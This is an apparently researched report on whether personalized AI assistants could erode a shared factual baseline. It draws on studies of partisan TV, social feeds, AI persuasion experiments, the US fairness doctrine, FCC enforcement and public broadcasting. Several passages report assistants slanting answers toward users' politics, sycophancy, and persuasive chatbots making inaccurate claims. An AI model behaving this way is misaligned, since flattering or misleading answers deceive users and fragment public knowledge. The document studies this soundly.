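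In the model, people pick a channel that suits them, its slant moves their views, and they then like the channel even more. If they had no preference for like-minded news, most of the polarization in the model would go away. A personalized assistant could produce a similar feedback loop without anyone picking a channel, because its slant would adapt to the user.

None of this shows what Fox viewers came to believe. The best evidence for that comes from a field experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes the participants as 763 mostly strong conservatives who watched an average of 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week. The researchers offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for most of September 2020,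 and used weekly quizzes to check that they were watching.

The two channels took different sides and also covered different facts. Fox reported almost nothing about how American COVID-19 infection rates compared with those of other countries, while CNN covered the severity of the pandemic intensively. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, in which an outlet reports the true information that helps its side and leaves out the rest.

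According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, people paid to watch CNN became 6 points more likely than people who weren't to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They also became 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, but their party identification didn't change. Lempinen adds that their views on policing, climate change and race barely changed, and that they didn't come to trust CNN more but became more likely to think that Fox would ignore a mistake by Donald Trump.

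Two months later, most of them had gone back to Fox and the differences had largely disappeared. If beliefs fade this quickly, a single slanted answer from an assistant probably does little lasting harm. But the fading suggests that Fox had been continually reinforcing its viewers' beliefs, and an assistant that people consult every day could do the same.

This was a large change in people's news, averaging 5.8 hours of CNN a week, and it went against what they already believed. A personalized assistant would mostly give people more of what they already believe. *Media Measurement Matters*, which used records of people's media use, found that partisan media changed attitudes only slightly among people whose news was already one-sided, and that these changes came mainly from sources on their own side.

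Few Americans get news as one-sided as the people in Broockman and Kalla's experiment. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) analyzed billions of viewing and browsing records from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that 17% of Americans were in partisan news audiences on television and about 4% online. For most people, other news would therefore weaken the effect of what their assistant told them.

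### Feeds and search engines did less than people feared

Social media feeds resemble personalized AI assistants more closely than television does, since software picks different content for each user. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users and then measured their attitudes.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment that replaced people's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. This considerably changed what they saw. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, more from moderate friends. After three months, their polarization and political knowledge had not changed significantly.

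*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a more direct test of one-sided information, in which researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Participants saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs, including belief in false claims.

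Political ads are perhaps the closest thing on these platforms to messages tailored to a user's politics, because campaigns aim most of them at their own supporters. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political ads for random subsets of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users for six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout among either Democrats or Republicans.

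One of the Meta experiments did change what people knew, as happened with the Fox viewers. The researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months. Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that these users saw much less political news and that their knowledge of it became markedly less accurate. Their political attitudes did not change.

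A more recent experiment on X (formerly Twitter) gives a reason to be careful about concluding that personalized feeds are politically harmless. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that the Meta researchers tested what happens when people who are used to an algorithm lose it. If the algorithm has lasting effects, switching it off may change nothing.

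An experiment in the summer of 2023 randomly assigned 4,965 American social media users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. For people who started with the algorithm, turning it off had no significant effect on political attitudes. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the political questions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Partisanship and hostility toward the other party didn't change in either group.

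The researchers explain that the algorithm showed people more conservative content, and some of them began following conservative activists. They kept following those activists after the algorithm was turned off, so their feeds never went back to how they had been. The evidence on turning the algorithm on is weaker than the evidence on turning it off, since it comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed when three-quarters of users had the default. Still, it suggests that if researchers turn off an assistant's memory for a few weeks and see no change, they will have learned little about how memory affected people over the previous year.

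Search engines are the closest comparison to assistants because people go to both with questions. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) used a browser extension to record real users' results during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The news people chose to visit was more partisan than the news Google showed them, so the partisanship of what they read came mainly from their own choices. *Novelty in News Search*, which reviews audits of search engines, also concludes that fears of filter bubbles are overstated and that search can broaden the range of news people read.

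That may not hold for assistants. A search user can click on a link to an unfamiliar source, but when an assistant's answer favors the user's views, the screen may show no opposing ones.

### What conversations with AI do to people's views

Researchers have also tested AI directly, mostly by asking it to persuade people. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main 2024 presidential candidates. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, several times the effect of a typical political ad. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points.

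The chatbots persuaded people mainly by presenting facts and evidence, and they became less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from doing so. Some of the claims they presented as fact were wrong, and in all three countries the chatbots arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a model persuasive in a much larger set of experiments, with almost 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the message to the individual increased persuasion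 by less than one percentage point.

That last result is somewhat reassuring, but the models were using personal details to argue for a position the researchers had chosen. A personalized assistant has no fixed position to argue for. The worry is that it will give Democrats and Republicans whichever facts suit their party, and the experiment didn't test that.

Assistants also aren't normally trying to persuade anyone. CITP, whose audit found the slant in ChatGPT's personalized answers, cites an experiment closer to ordinary use. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 935 registered voters discussed the presidential candidates with a model over five exchanges. Nobody had told the models to favor a side, yet the Democratic candidate's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The models' ordinary lean apparently changed some people's minds, at least during the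 experiment.

CITP found that memory moved answers toward the user's own party by less than a tenth of a point on a scale where an answer that strongly favors one side scores 3. If a chatbot openly campaigning for a candidate would score 3, and persuasion is proportional to slant, a personalized answer would have about 3% of the effect of Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot. That is roughly a tenth of a point on the 100-point scale, which is negligible for a single answer.

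But people may ask hundreds of questions a year. The effects of the answers could add up, or each could fade before the next, as the Fox viewers' new beliefs did. The calculation is also about preferences between candidates, whereas a person can miss a fact without being persuaded of anything.

### Assistants could also bring beliefs together

Much of the same evidence supports the opposite prediction, that a few widely used assistants will leave people with more beliefs in common. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, language models that shared a political lean moved voters in the same direction.

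The most encouraging experiment is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 then argued against the theory by responding to those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The conversations were highly personalized in which objections the model answered, but they moved people toward the same facts.

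Assistants can also teach people about politics when they aren't correcting anyone. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in Britain to research political issues with a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the two groups improved by about the same amount. If that holds in everyday use, people could replace search with an assistant without becoming less informed.

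Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Users of rival assistants may therefore share some false beliefs.

These results show that assistants can give people the same facts, but not that they do so in ordinary use. Costello and colleagues told their model to argue against the user's belief. A commercial assistant that has learned to please its users may be less likely to do this, and people who like their conspiracy theory may not ask it to.

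### The least tested step

The evidence is weakest on how the answers people get in ordinary use affect what they believe months later. CITP's reported results cover ChatGPT's answers, but not what participants believed after reading them. The persuasion experiments measure people's views, but after conversations that researchers designed, usually with a model told which side to take. None of these studies followed a population over time to see whether personalized answers made people's factual beliefs diverge or shared assistants made them converge.

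A study that did so would need to randomly assign people to use an assistant with or without memory for several months, ideally starting with new users, given what happened on X. It would have to record the answers they received and test their knowledge of the facts in those answers, with a small payment for getting them right. It would also need many participants, because the effect of a slightly different paragraph about tariffs is likely to be far smaller than the differences of 6 or 7 points that Broockman and Kalla found after replacing hours of television each week.

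## What did the fairness doctrine require, and did it work?

The fairness doctrine required American radio and television stations to air more than one side of public controversies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, set out the rule in a 1949 report and abolished it in 1987. The doctrine put some people on the air whom stations would have kept off, and it probably also made some stations avoid controversy. There is little evidence on whether it left audiences with more facts in common.

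### What stations had to do

The fairness doctrine required stations to cover public issues adequately and to reflect opposing views accurately in that coverage, according to *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court decision that upheld the doctrine. A station had to pay for the coverage itself if no sponsor would, and had to find a suitable program if nobody offered one.

Under the doctrine, the FCC judged a station's programming as a whole and didn't require equal time for each side. A station that ran an hour in favor of a new highway could meet its duty with a few short interviews with opponents over the next month, and it could choose the opponents. Someone who heard only the first program might never hear the case against the highway.

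In 1967, the FCC turned two parts of the doctrine into stricter rules. Under the personal-attack rule, a station that aired an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a controversial issue had a week to notify that person, send a tape, script or summary of the attack, and offer time to reply. Under the political-editorial rule, a station that endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to do the same for the candidate's opponents. Stations could usually choose who spoke for the other side, but not under these two rules. The personal-attack rule didn't cover newscasts, news interviews or candidates' attacks on one another.

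The FCC relied mostly on complaints from the public to find violations. A person who complained had to name the station, the issue and the date, and give reasons to think the station's overall programming had left out the other side. Staff dismissed most complaints at this stage. For the rest, the FCC asked the station to respond and then decided whether the station had acted reasonably. A station that lost usually only had to air the other side.

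Stations faced a more serious risk when their licenses expired, which happened every three years at the time of *Red Lion*. In 1970, the FCC refused to renew the license of WXUR, a Pennsylvania radio station owned by a fundamentalist seminary, partly because the station had broken the fairness rules. In a more famous case, civil rights activists accused WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, of shutting Black residents and their views out of its programs. The FCC renewed WLBT's license anyway, but a federal court threw out the renewal in 1969.

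### The *Red Lion* case

On November 27, 1964, WGCB, a small Pennsylvania radio station, aired a 15-minute program by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. He said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give Cook the time whether or not he would pay for it.

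The station's owner, the Red Lion Broadcasting Company, argued that this violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court heard the case together with a challenge to the 1967 rules and sided with the FCC without dissent.

The Court relied mainly on the scarcity of radio spectrum. Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so the government has to decide who may broadcast. If 100 people want licenses and there are only 10 frequencies, 90 people will go without. The Court reasoned that the 10 who get licenses have no better constitutional claim to them than the other 90. Since the government could have made all 100 take turns, it could also take the milder step of giving a license to one person and requiring that person to share some airtime. The Court put the rights of viewers and listeners before those of broadcasters.

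The broadcasters replied that frequencies were no longer scarce. The Supreme Court disagreed, citing FCC figures for the 100 largest television markets. Broadcasters were using or had claimed all 264 commercial VHF channels there, although 84 of the 297 in the newer UHF band were still free. The Court added that existing stations owed much of their advantage to the government, which had picked them first.

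The broadcasters also warned that stations would drop controversial subjects if covering them meant giving away airtime. The Court called this speculative, because the networks were still covering such subjects and the FCC could insist that they continue. But it said it could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the volume and quality of coverage.

In oral argument before the Supreme Court, the station's lawyer pointed out that the FCC had treated the truth of the broadcast as immaterial. The station would have owed Cook a reply even if everything Hargis said about him was accurate.

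### How the FCC ended the doctrine

In a 1985 report, the FCC agreed with broadcasters that the doctrine discouraged them from covering controversial subjects. A station that covered a controversy could have to air a reply and could face complaints and legal fees, all of which it could avoid by ignoring the subject. The duty to cover public issues was supposed to stop stations from doing this, but the FCC apparently enforced that duty only once, in 1976, against a West Virginia radio station that had neglected to cover strip mining.

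*Petition for Special Relief* (Barrett, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a filing by former FCC commissioners and senior staff, points out that the FCC found this chilling effect even though it rarely enforced the doctrine and usually deferred to stations' editorial judgment. Light enforcement therefore didn't make the rule harmless. However, much of the evidence for the effect came from broadcasters, who wanted to get rid of the doctrine.

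The FCC kept the doctrine in 1985, partly because it wasn't sure it had the power to drop it. In 1959, Congress had amended the broadcasting law to mention a duty to allow discussion of conflicting views. In a history for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Shu (2009) says this amendment made the doctrine law. A federal appeals court decided in 1986 that it had not, which left the FCC free to drop the doctrine.

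The FCC ended the doctrine in a case about advertisements for a nuclear power plant. In 1982, WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran ads that called the plant a sound investment. An activist group, the Syracuse Peace Council, complained that the station hadn't aired the case against the plant, and in 1984 the FCC agreed. The station's owner appealed, and a court told the FCC to consider the owner's argument that the doctrine was unconstitutional. In June 1987, while the FCC was considering it, Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. In August, the FCC ruled for the station and abolished the doctrine.

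The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* (2011) says that the FCC found the doctrine unconstitutional even under the weaker First Amendment protection that broadcasters get, but that no court had reviewed this finding. In 1989, an appeals court upheld the FCC's abolition of the doctrine on other grounds. The personal-attack and political-editorial rules lasted until 2000, when a court ordered the FCC to repeal them. The FCC removed the last of the doctrine's text from its rules in 2011.

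### Did repeal cause the talk radio boom?

If the doctrine had suppressed discussion, discussion should have increased after 1987. Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested this in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997) by counting the radio stations that used each type of format. The share of AM stations with an informational format, such as news or talk, rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. Hazlett and Sosa took this as evidence that the doctrine had held such programming back.

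But radio was changing for other reasons. Music had been moving to FM, where it sounds better, and AM stations needed something else to play. Satellites made it cheap to send one show to hundreds of stations, and toll-free numbers let listeners anywhere in the country call in. Rush Limbaugh's national show, which began in 1988, benefited from all these changes. Repeal also freed FM stations, but most of them kept playing music, so repeal alone can't explain the AM boom. Mergers between radio companies are a weaker explanation, because Congress didn't lift the national limit on station ownership until 1996.

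Most likely, many AM stations would have switched to talk even without repeal, but repeal made it cheaper and safer for them to choose opinionated hosts. Limbaugh treated the doctrine's possible return as a threat. The Pew Research Center quotes him saying that the American left wanted to deny his program First Amendment protection, though the liberal host Ed Schultz called the threat a straw man.

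Even if repeal caused all of the growth, a count of formats doesn't show whether stations presented more than one side or what listeners learned. A station that replaced three hours of music with three hours of Limbaugh would count as more informational. Repeal probably helped with the doctrine's first aim, getting stations to discuss public issues, and hurt its second, getting them to air contrasting views.

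People who blame repeal for political polarization probably exaggerate its effect. Hargis built a national audience while the doctrine was in force. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox News had moved votes toward Republicans, but Fox News is a cable channel and needs no broadcast license.

### How both parties used broadcast rules against critics

*Red Lion*, a dispute between a journalist and a small radio station, was also part of a Democratic campaign against conservative radio. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described the campaign in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). Under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, the Democratic National Committee supported Cook's work and encouraged people to demand reply time from stations that aired right-wing programs. Bill Ruder, who had worked in the Kennedy administration, told Friendly that the strategy was to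 "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. This could work without the FCC ruling against anyone, since a small station could avoid the trouble by dropping Hargis.

The Nixon administration put similar pressure on the national networks. In 1970, the White House aide Charles Colson visited network executives to complain about their coverage, and reported that they were nervous about the government imposing its own idea of balance. Two years later, Nixon predicted on tape that the Washington Post, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licenses. People with ties to Nixon then challenged the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. These challenges relied more on the licensing system than on the fairness doctrine, but a station's record on fairness could count against it at renewal, so broadcasters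 had reason to fear both.

### The rules that survive

The equal-time rule is one of two related rules that outlived the doctrine. It is older than the doctrine and requires a station that lets one candidate on the air to offer the others a comparable opportunity. News interviews have been exempt since 1959. In 2006, FCC staff decided that this exemption covered the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show*, and other talk shows came to assume it covered theirs too.

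In January 2026, the FCC (2026) told television stations not to rely on that assumption. It said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify, and that a program with partisan motives could not. There was some reason for concern about balance. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* cites a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, of 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials on late-night shows in the second half of 2025. But the notice addressed only television, even though the equal-time law also covers radio, where conservative talk dominates.

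Soon after the notice, the FCC began investigating ABC's daytime talk show *The View* (Terry and Ugland, 2026, *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*). Tani (2026) reports in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show had booked fewer candidates since February. A rule intended to give more candidates access to the public seems to have kept some off the air, as broadcasters in *Red Lion* had predicted the fairness doctrine would.

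The other surviving rule, the news-distortion policy, is the closest American broadcasting law comes to a requirement about facts. It dates from the same 1949 report, which forbade stations to "distort or suppress the basic factual information" that fair discussion depends on. As Barrett and colleagues explain, the FCC later made violations very difficult to prove. A complainant must show that the distortion was deliberate, concerned a significant event and involved the station's management. The evidence must also come from outside the broadcast.

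A manager's written instructions or unused footage might count as evidence of a violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission’s (FCC’s) Authority Over Broadcasters’ Programming* (2025). Showing that a report was false, or that the station should have known it was false, is not enough. The FCC found violations in only eight cases between 1969 and 2019, only one of them after 1985.

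Since early 2025, the FCC has been much more willing to invoke the policy. That January, its staff dismissed a complaint about how CBS edited a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris. Within weeks, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC obtained the unedited transcript, published it and asked the public to comment. The investigation was still open in December. In March 2026, Carr accused broadcasters of "hoaxes and news distortions" and warned that they would lose their licenses if they didn't change course, as First Amendment scholars recount in TechFreedom's *“Fake Polls,” News Distortion, Broadcast Hoaxes and the First Amendment* (2026). In October, he threatened them with legal action for reporting on fake polls.

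The FCC also ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for license renewal years early. Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) notes that the agency hadn't used this power in more than half a century. The FCC's official reason was that ABC's diversity programs might have broken employment rules, but the order came shortly after a joke by ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel had angered President Trump. On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review because she found that ABC was likely to prove illegal retaliation for its speech. Kunzelman and Bedayn, in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*, quote her as writing, "This is not a close case." They add that she declined to forbid unspecified future threats, and that the FCC called the ruling wrong on the facts and the law.

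ABC had changed its programming long before this ruling. It suspended Kimmel in September 2025 after Carr, discussing possible action against the network, said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way." *The View* cut its bookings during an investigation, though there had been no final decision against it. Clear legal limits on what the FCC can punish don't much help a broadcaster that would rather change its programs than spend a year in court.

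Barrett and colleagues, who include five Republican and two Democratic former commissioners, want the FCC to repeal its news-distortion policy. Law360's *FCC Turns Away Effort To Repeal News Distortion Rules* reports that FCC staff dismissed an advocacy group's petition to reconsider how the agency enforces the policy.

### What carries over to assistants

The fairness doctrine required stations to air contrasting opinions, but it didn't require those opinions to rest on the same facts. A station could have met its duty by inviting two guests to discuss tariffs, even if one claimed that washing machines cost 12% more and the other claimed that the price hadn't changed. Its listeners would have been no closer to agreeing on the price. The news-distortion policy does concern facts, but it requires proof that managers deliberately distorted them. An assistant may emphasize different facts for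 different users without any manager having decided that it should.

The doctrine also required balance across a station's programming as a whole, which was reasonable when every listener could hear the same programs. The same test could miss one-sided answers from a personalized assistant. If an assistant gave Democrats only the case against a tariff and Republicans only the case for it, its answers would be balanced overall, even though each user saw only one side. A rule meant to protect a shared factual baseline would have to consider what each person receives.

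The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Red Lion* doesn't easily apply to AI assistants either, since one company's assistant doesn't stop another company from offering its own. The history of enforcement is more relevant. Officials of both parties used vague standards such as fairness and the public interest to pressure their critics, and a rule that let a regulator decide which answers were fair would invite the same abuse. A rule that only required assistants to give two users the same facts would leave less to the regulator's judgment, although someone would still have to decide which facts to compare.

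The biggest practical difference is that anyone could monitor a broadcast. In 1964, volunteers working with the United Church of Christ watched WLBT for a week and recorded what it aired, which gave them evidence to challenge its license. The person with the strongest reason to complain might still have missed the program, so the personal-attack rule made stations notify the people they had attacked. The public can't monitor people's conversations with ChatGPT, so a regulator that waited for complaints, as the FCC did, would miss most of the problem.

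## What do public broadcasting mandates show about creating common knowledge?

The fairness doctrine tried to change what private stations aired. Governments have more often tried to create common knowledge, meaning facts that people know and can assume others know too, by adding to what the media already provide. They fund a public broadcaster that must be accurate and impartial, and they require other companies to carry it or display it prominently. In an emergency, they send the same short message to every phone in an area. These measures can get the same information to almost everyone, but they don't stop other sources from contradicting it or leaving it out.

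### What public broadcasters have to do

The BBC's Royal Charter requires it to provide impartial news and to serve all audiences. The regulator Ofcom enforces a Broadcasting Code, which also applies to commercial television and radio. According to *Watch this Space* (2026), a policy paper from Britain's Department for Culture, Media and Sport, the Code requires broadcasters to report news with "due accuracy and due impartiality". "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a report on vaccines needn't give equal time to someone who thinks they contain microchips. Between 2022 and 2025, Ofcom received about 56,000 complaints a year about programs.

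Unlike the fairness doctrine, the duty of accuracy requires a British news program that reports the price of washing machines to get it right. But the Code lets editors decide which stories to cover and which facts to put first. GB News and Channel 4 News both have to follow it, and their coverage is still clearly different.

A duty of accuracy does not guarantee accuracy. In November 2025, the BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned after the Telegraph published a leaked memo about a documentary. The program had joined two parts of a Donald Trump speech, spoken about 50 minutes apart, so that they sounded like one passage. The error took a year to become a scandal, even though anyone could have compared the program with a recording of the speech.

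The American mandate was weaker. The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public television and radio. The Act required "strict adherence to objectivity and balance" in programs on controversial subjects, but in 1975 a federal appeals court decided that the Federal Communications Commission had no power to enforce this clause. Congress could still cut the budget if it objected to a program.

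In 2025, Congress cut all federal funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB). President Trump accused NPR and the television network PBS of bias in a May executive order, and in July he signed a law that canceled the CPB's $1.1 billion in funding for the next two years. The CPB's board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. NPR and PBS still exist, but many small rural stations had depended on the federal money. By then, far more Democrats than Republicans trusted either network, so the networks were no longer a source that many Republicans shared with Democrats.

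The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) received about $1.60 a year per American, while the license fee that funds the BBC raises roughly £55 a year per person in Britain. The United States therefore provides little evidence about what a large public broadcaster can do.

### Do people learn more from public broadcasters?

Countries with strong public broadcasters tend to have better-informed citizens. For *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (2009), James Curran, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues analyzed news coverage in four countries in early 2007, then tested the knowledge of about 1,000 adults in each. Public service television dominated in Denmark and Finland, Britain had a mix of public and commercial channels, and the American system was almost entirely commercial.

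Fewer than 40% of Americans could identify the Kyoto accords as a treaty on climate change, compared with about 60% of Britons and 80% of Danes and Finns. The knowledge gap between university graduates and people with little education matters more for a shared factual baseline than these national figures. On public affairs questions, that gap was about 40 percentage points in the United States, 14 in Britain and 13 in Finland, and it was not statistically significant in Denmark.

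Scheduling may be one reason. The main Danish and Finnish channels showed news several times during the evening, so people who had turned on the television for something else often saw it. This fits Prior's finding that a taste for entertainment made little difference to political knowledge among Americans without cable or internet access.

But the four countries differ in more than television. Denmark and Finland are small, relatively equal societies with good schools, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto treaty, so Americans had less reason to know about it. Curran and colleagues concluded that broader social conditions mattered more than how a country organized its media.

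Comparing people within a country avoids some of these problems but introduces self-selection. People who watch the BBC's news may know more because they were already interested in politics. In *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013), Stuart Soroka and colleagues tried to correct for this using surveys from Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Britain. They used propensity scores, which estimate how likely each person is to watch public television given their other characteristics. Researchers can then compare viewers with non-viewers who seemed equally likely to watch.

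On average, people who watched public broadcasters' news knew more about current affairs than similar people who watched commercial news. The advantage varied between countries and was generally larger where the broadcaster had more legal independence, more public funding and a bigger audience. Six countries are too few to tell which of these factors mattered. Propensity scores also can't adjust for anything the surveys didn't measure, such as a lifelong habit of discussing politics.

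DCMS says that people who use public broadcasters' news are better at identifying important facts, trust institutions more and are less polarized. Self-selection could also explain this, since people who distrust institutions have a reason to avoid the BBC. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that good public broadcasting teaches people something. It doesn't show that a new public source would have the same effect on people who have plenty of alternatives.

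### Carriage and prominence

A public broadcaster can't inform people who never come across it. Carriage rules require distributors to include certain channels. American law, for example, requires cable companies to carry local stations. Prominence rules also make those channels easy to find. DCMS explains that in Britain, public service broadcasters operate the first five channels viewers find when they turn on the television.

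A channel's position on the dial influences what people watch, though Martin and Yurukoglu found that the effect was small for Fox News. Being one of the first five channels presumably helped more when there were few others.

A smart TV opens on a screen of apps, where a channel number is useless. The Media Act 2024 therefore extended prominence requirements to public broadcasters' on-demand services, such as BBC iPlayer. Ofcom's *Final report to the Secretary of State* recommended applying them to connected TV platforms with at least 700,000 active users. The media minister's statement to Parliament, *Television Selection Services and Electronic Programme Guides* (Murray, 2026), announced the regulations that name the platforms.

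These rules determine what people can find easily, but viewers can still open Netflix. Among people aged 16 to 24, streaming services and video platforms accounted for 74% of viewing time in 2024–25, according to DCMS.

### Emergency alerts

An emergency alert gives people much less choice. The authorities write a short warning, and mobile networks broadcast it to every compatible phone in an area without needing anyone's number. In January 2025, the British government sent a warning about Storm Éowyn to around 4.5 million people in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Britons can turn these alerts off, while Americans can turn off most of theirs but not national alerts.

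Emergency phone alerts are probably the closest governments come to creating common knowledge in the strict sense. Everyone in a train carriage gets the same words at the same moment and hears the other phones go off, so they know the others got the alert too. The network can't rewrite the warning for people who dislike the government, or leave out the wind speed for people who aren't interested in it.

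Alerts work partly because governments use them sparingly and for messages that few people have a political reason to reject. They can also give a whole population the same false information. In January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and a second alert correcting the false alarm came 38 minutes later.

### Broadcasters test AI assistants

Some people now get public broadcasters' reporting through AI assistants, which may use a BBC report to answer a question without the user seeing the report. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, describes a large test of how accurately assistants do this. Twenty-two organizations from 18 countries took part.

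The broadcasters chose 30 questions that audiences had asked and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing and context. They also rated whether each answer separated fact from opinion and whether it added opinions the source hadn't expressed.

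The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives that figure as the rate of misrepresentation. This is misleading because the most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and an answer could fail on sourcing simply because it gave no sources. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini had the worst result, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

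The share of answers with significant issues depended heavily on the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 46% of answers about how Trump had calculated his tariffs, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Some failures of context show how a selection of true facts can mislead. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, which suggests a share of about 11%. But according to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

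The participating journalists knew their organizations' reporting well, but those organizations want AI companies to treat that reporting better. The companies have since replaced the models, which were already improving at the time of the test. When the EBU and BBC compared only the BBC's results, the share of responses with significant issues had fallen from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. DCMS quoted the 51% figure in June 2026, eight months after the BBC published the lower one.

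The study also can't show whether two users in the same country would have received different facts, because each broadcaster collected only one answer to each question from each assistant. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the study does address consistency across users. It lists oversensitivity to the wording of a question as one way assistants fail, and gives sycophancy as an example.

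### What the broadcasters want

The EBU and BBC want AI companies to regularly publish results on the quality of their news answers by language and country. They also want publishers to control how assistants use their work, and regulators to consider making public broadcasters' content more prominent in assistants. The EBU's members have pressed European and national regulators to enforce existing laws, and they want independent monitoring to continue.

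Commercial publishers support some of this. The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025) reports that thousands of media outlets had joined a campaign that asks AI companies to get permission before using news and to make the original source "apparent and accessible". FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN* invites media organizations to endorse the campaign's five principles. In July 2026, the EBU went further and asked a United Nations meeting on AI governance to recognize public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

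Published test results would help people who care about a shared baseline, especially if the tests included different users. Payment and permission mostly concern who earns money from journalism. Prominence could serve both interests, but the broadcasters asking for it would also gain an audience.

### Britain's plan for trustworthy news

The British government has proposed extending prominence from television to social media. DCMS published the plan in June 2026 as a green paper, which invites comments before the government commits itself. The government would explore laws requiring social media companies, and possibly video platforms, to make news from public broadcasters easy to find. The requirement might also cover news from national and local publishers.

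DCMS connects the idea to the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. It cites Ofcom's view that recommendation algorithms helped spread misleading and divisive claims. It also argues that people can't easily make informed choices without media "based on shared and accurate facts", though it says it doesn't want a single narrative.

The practical change might be modest. *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the example of placing these publishers higher in the results when someone searches for news on a social or video platform. Ministers planned first to ask the platforms to change voluntarily, and to legislate if they refused.

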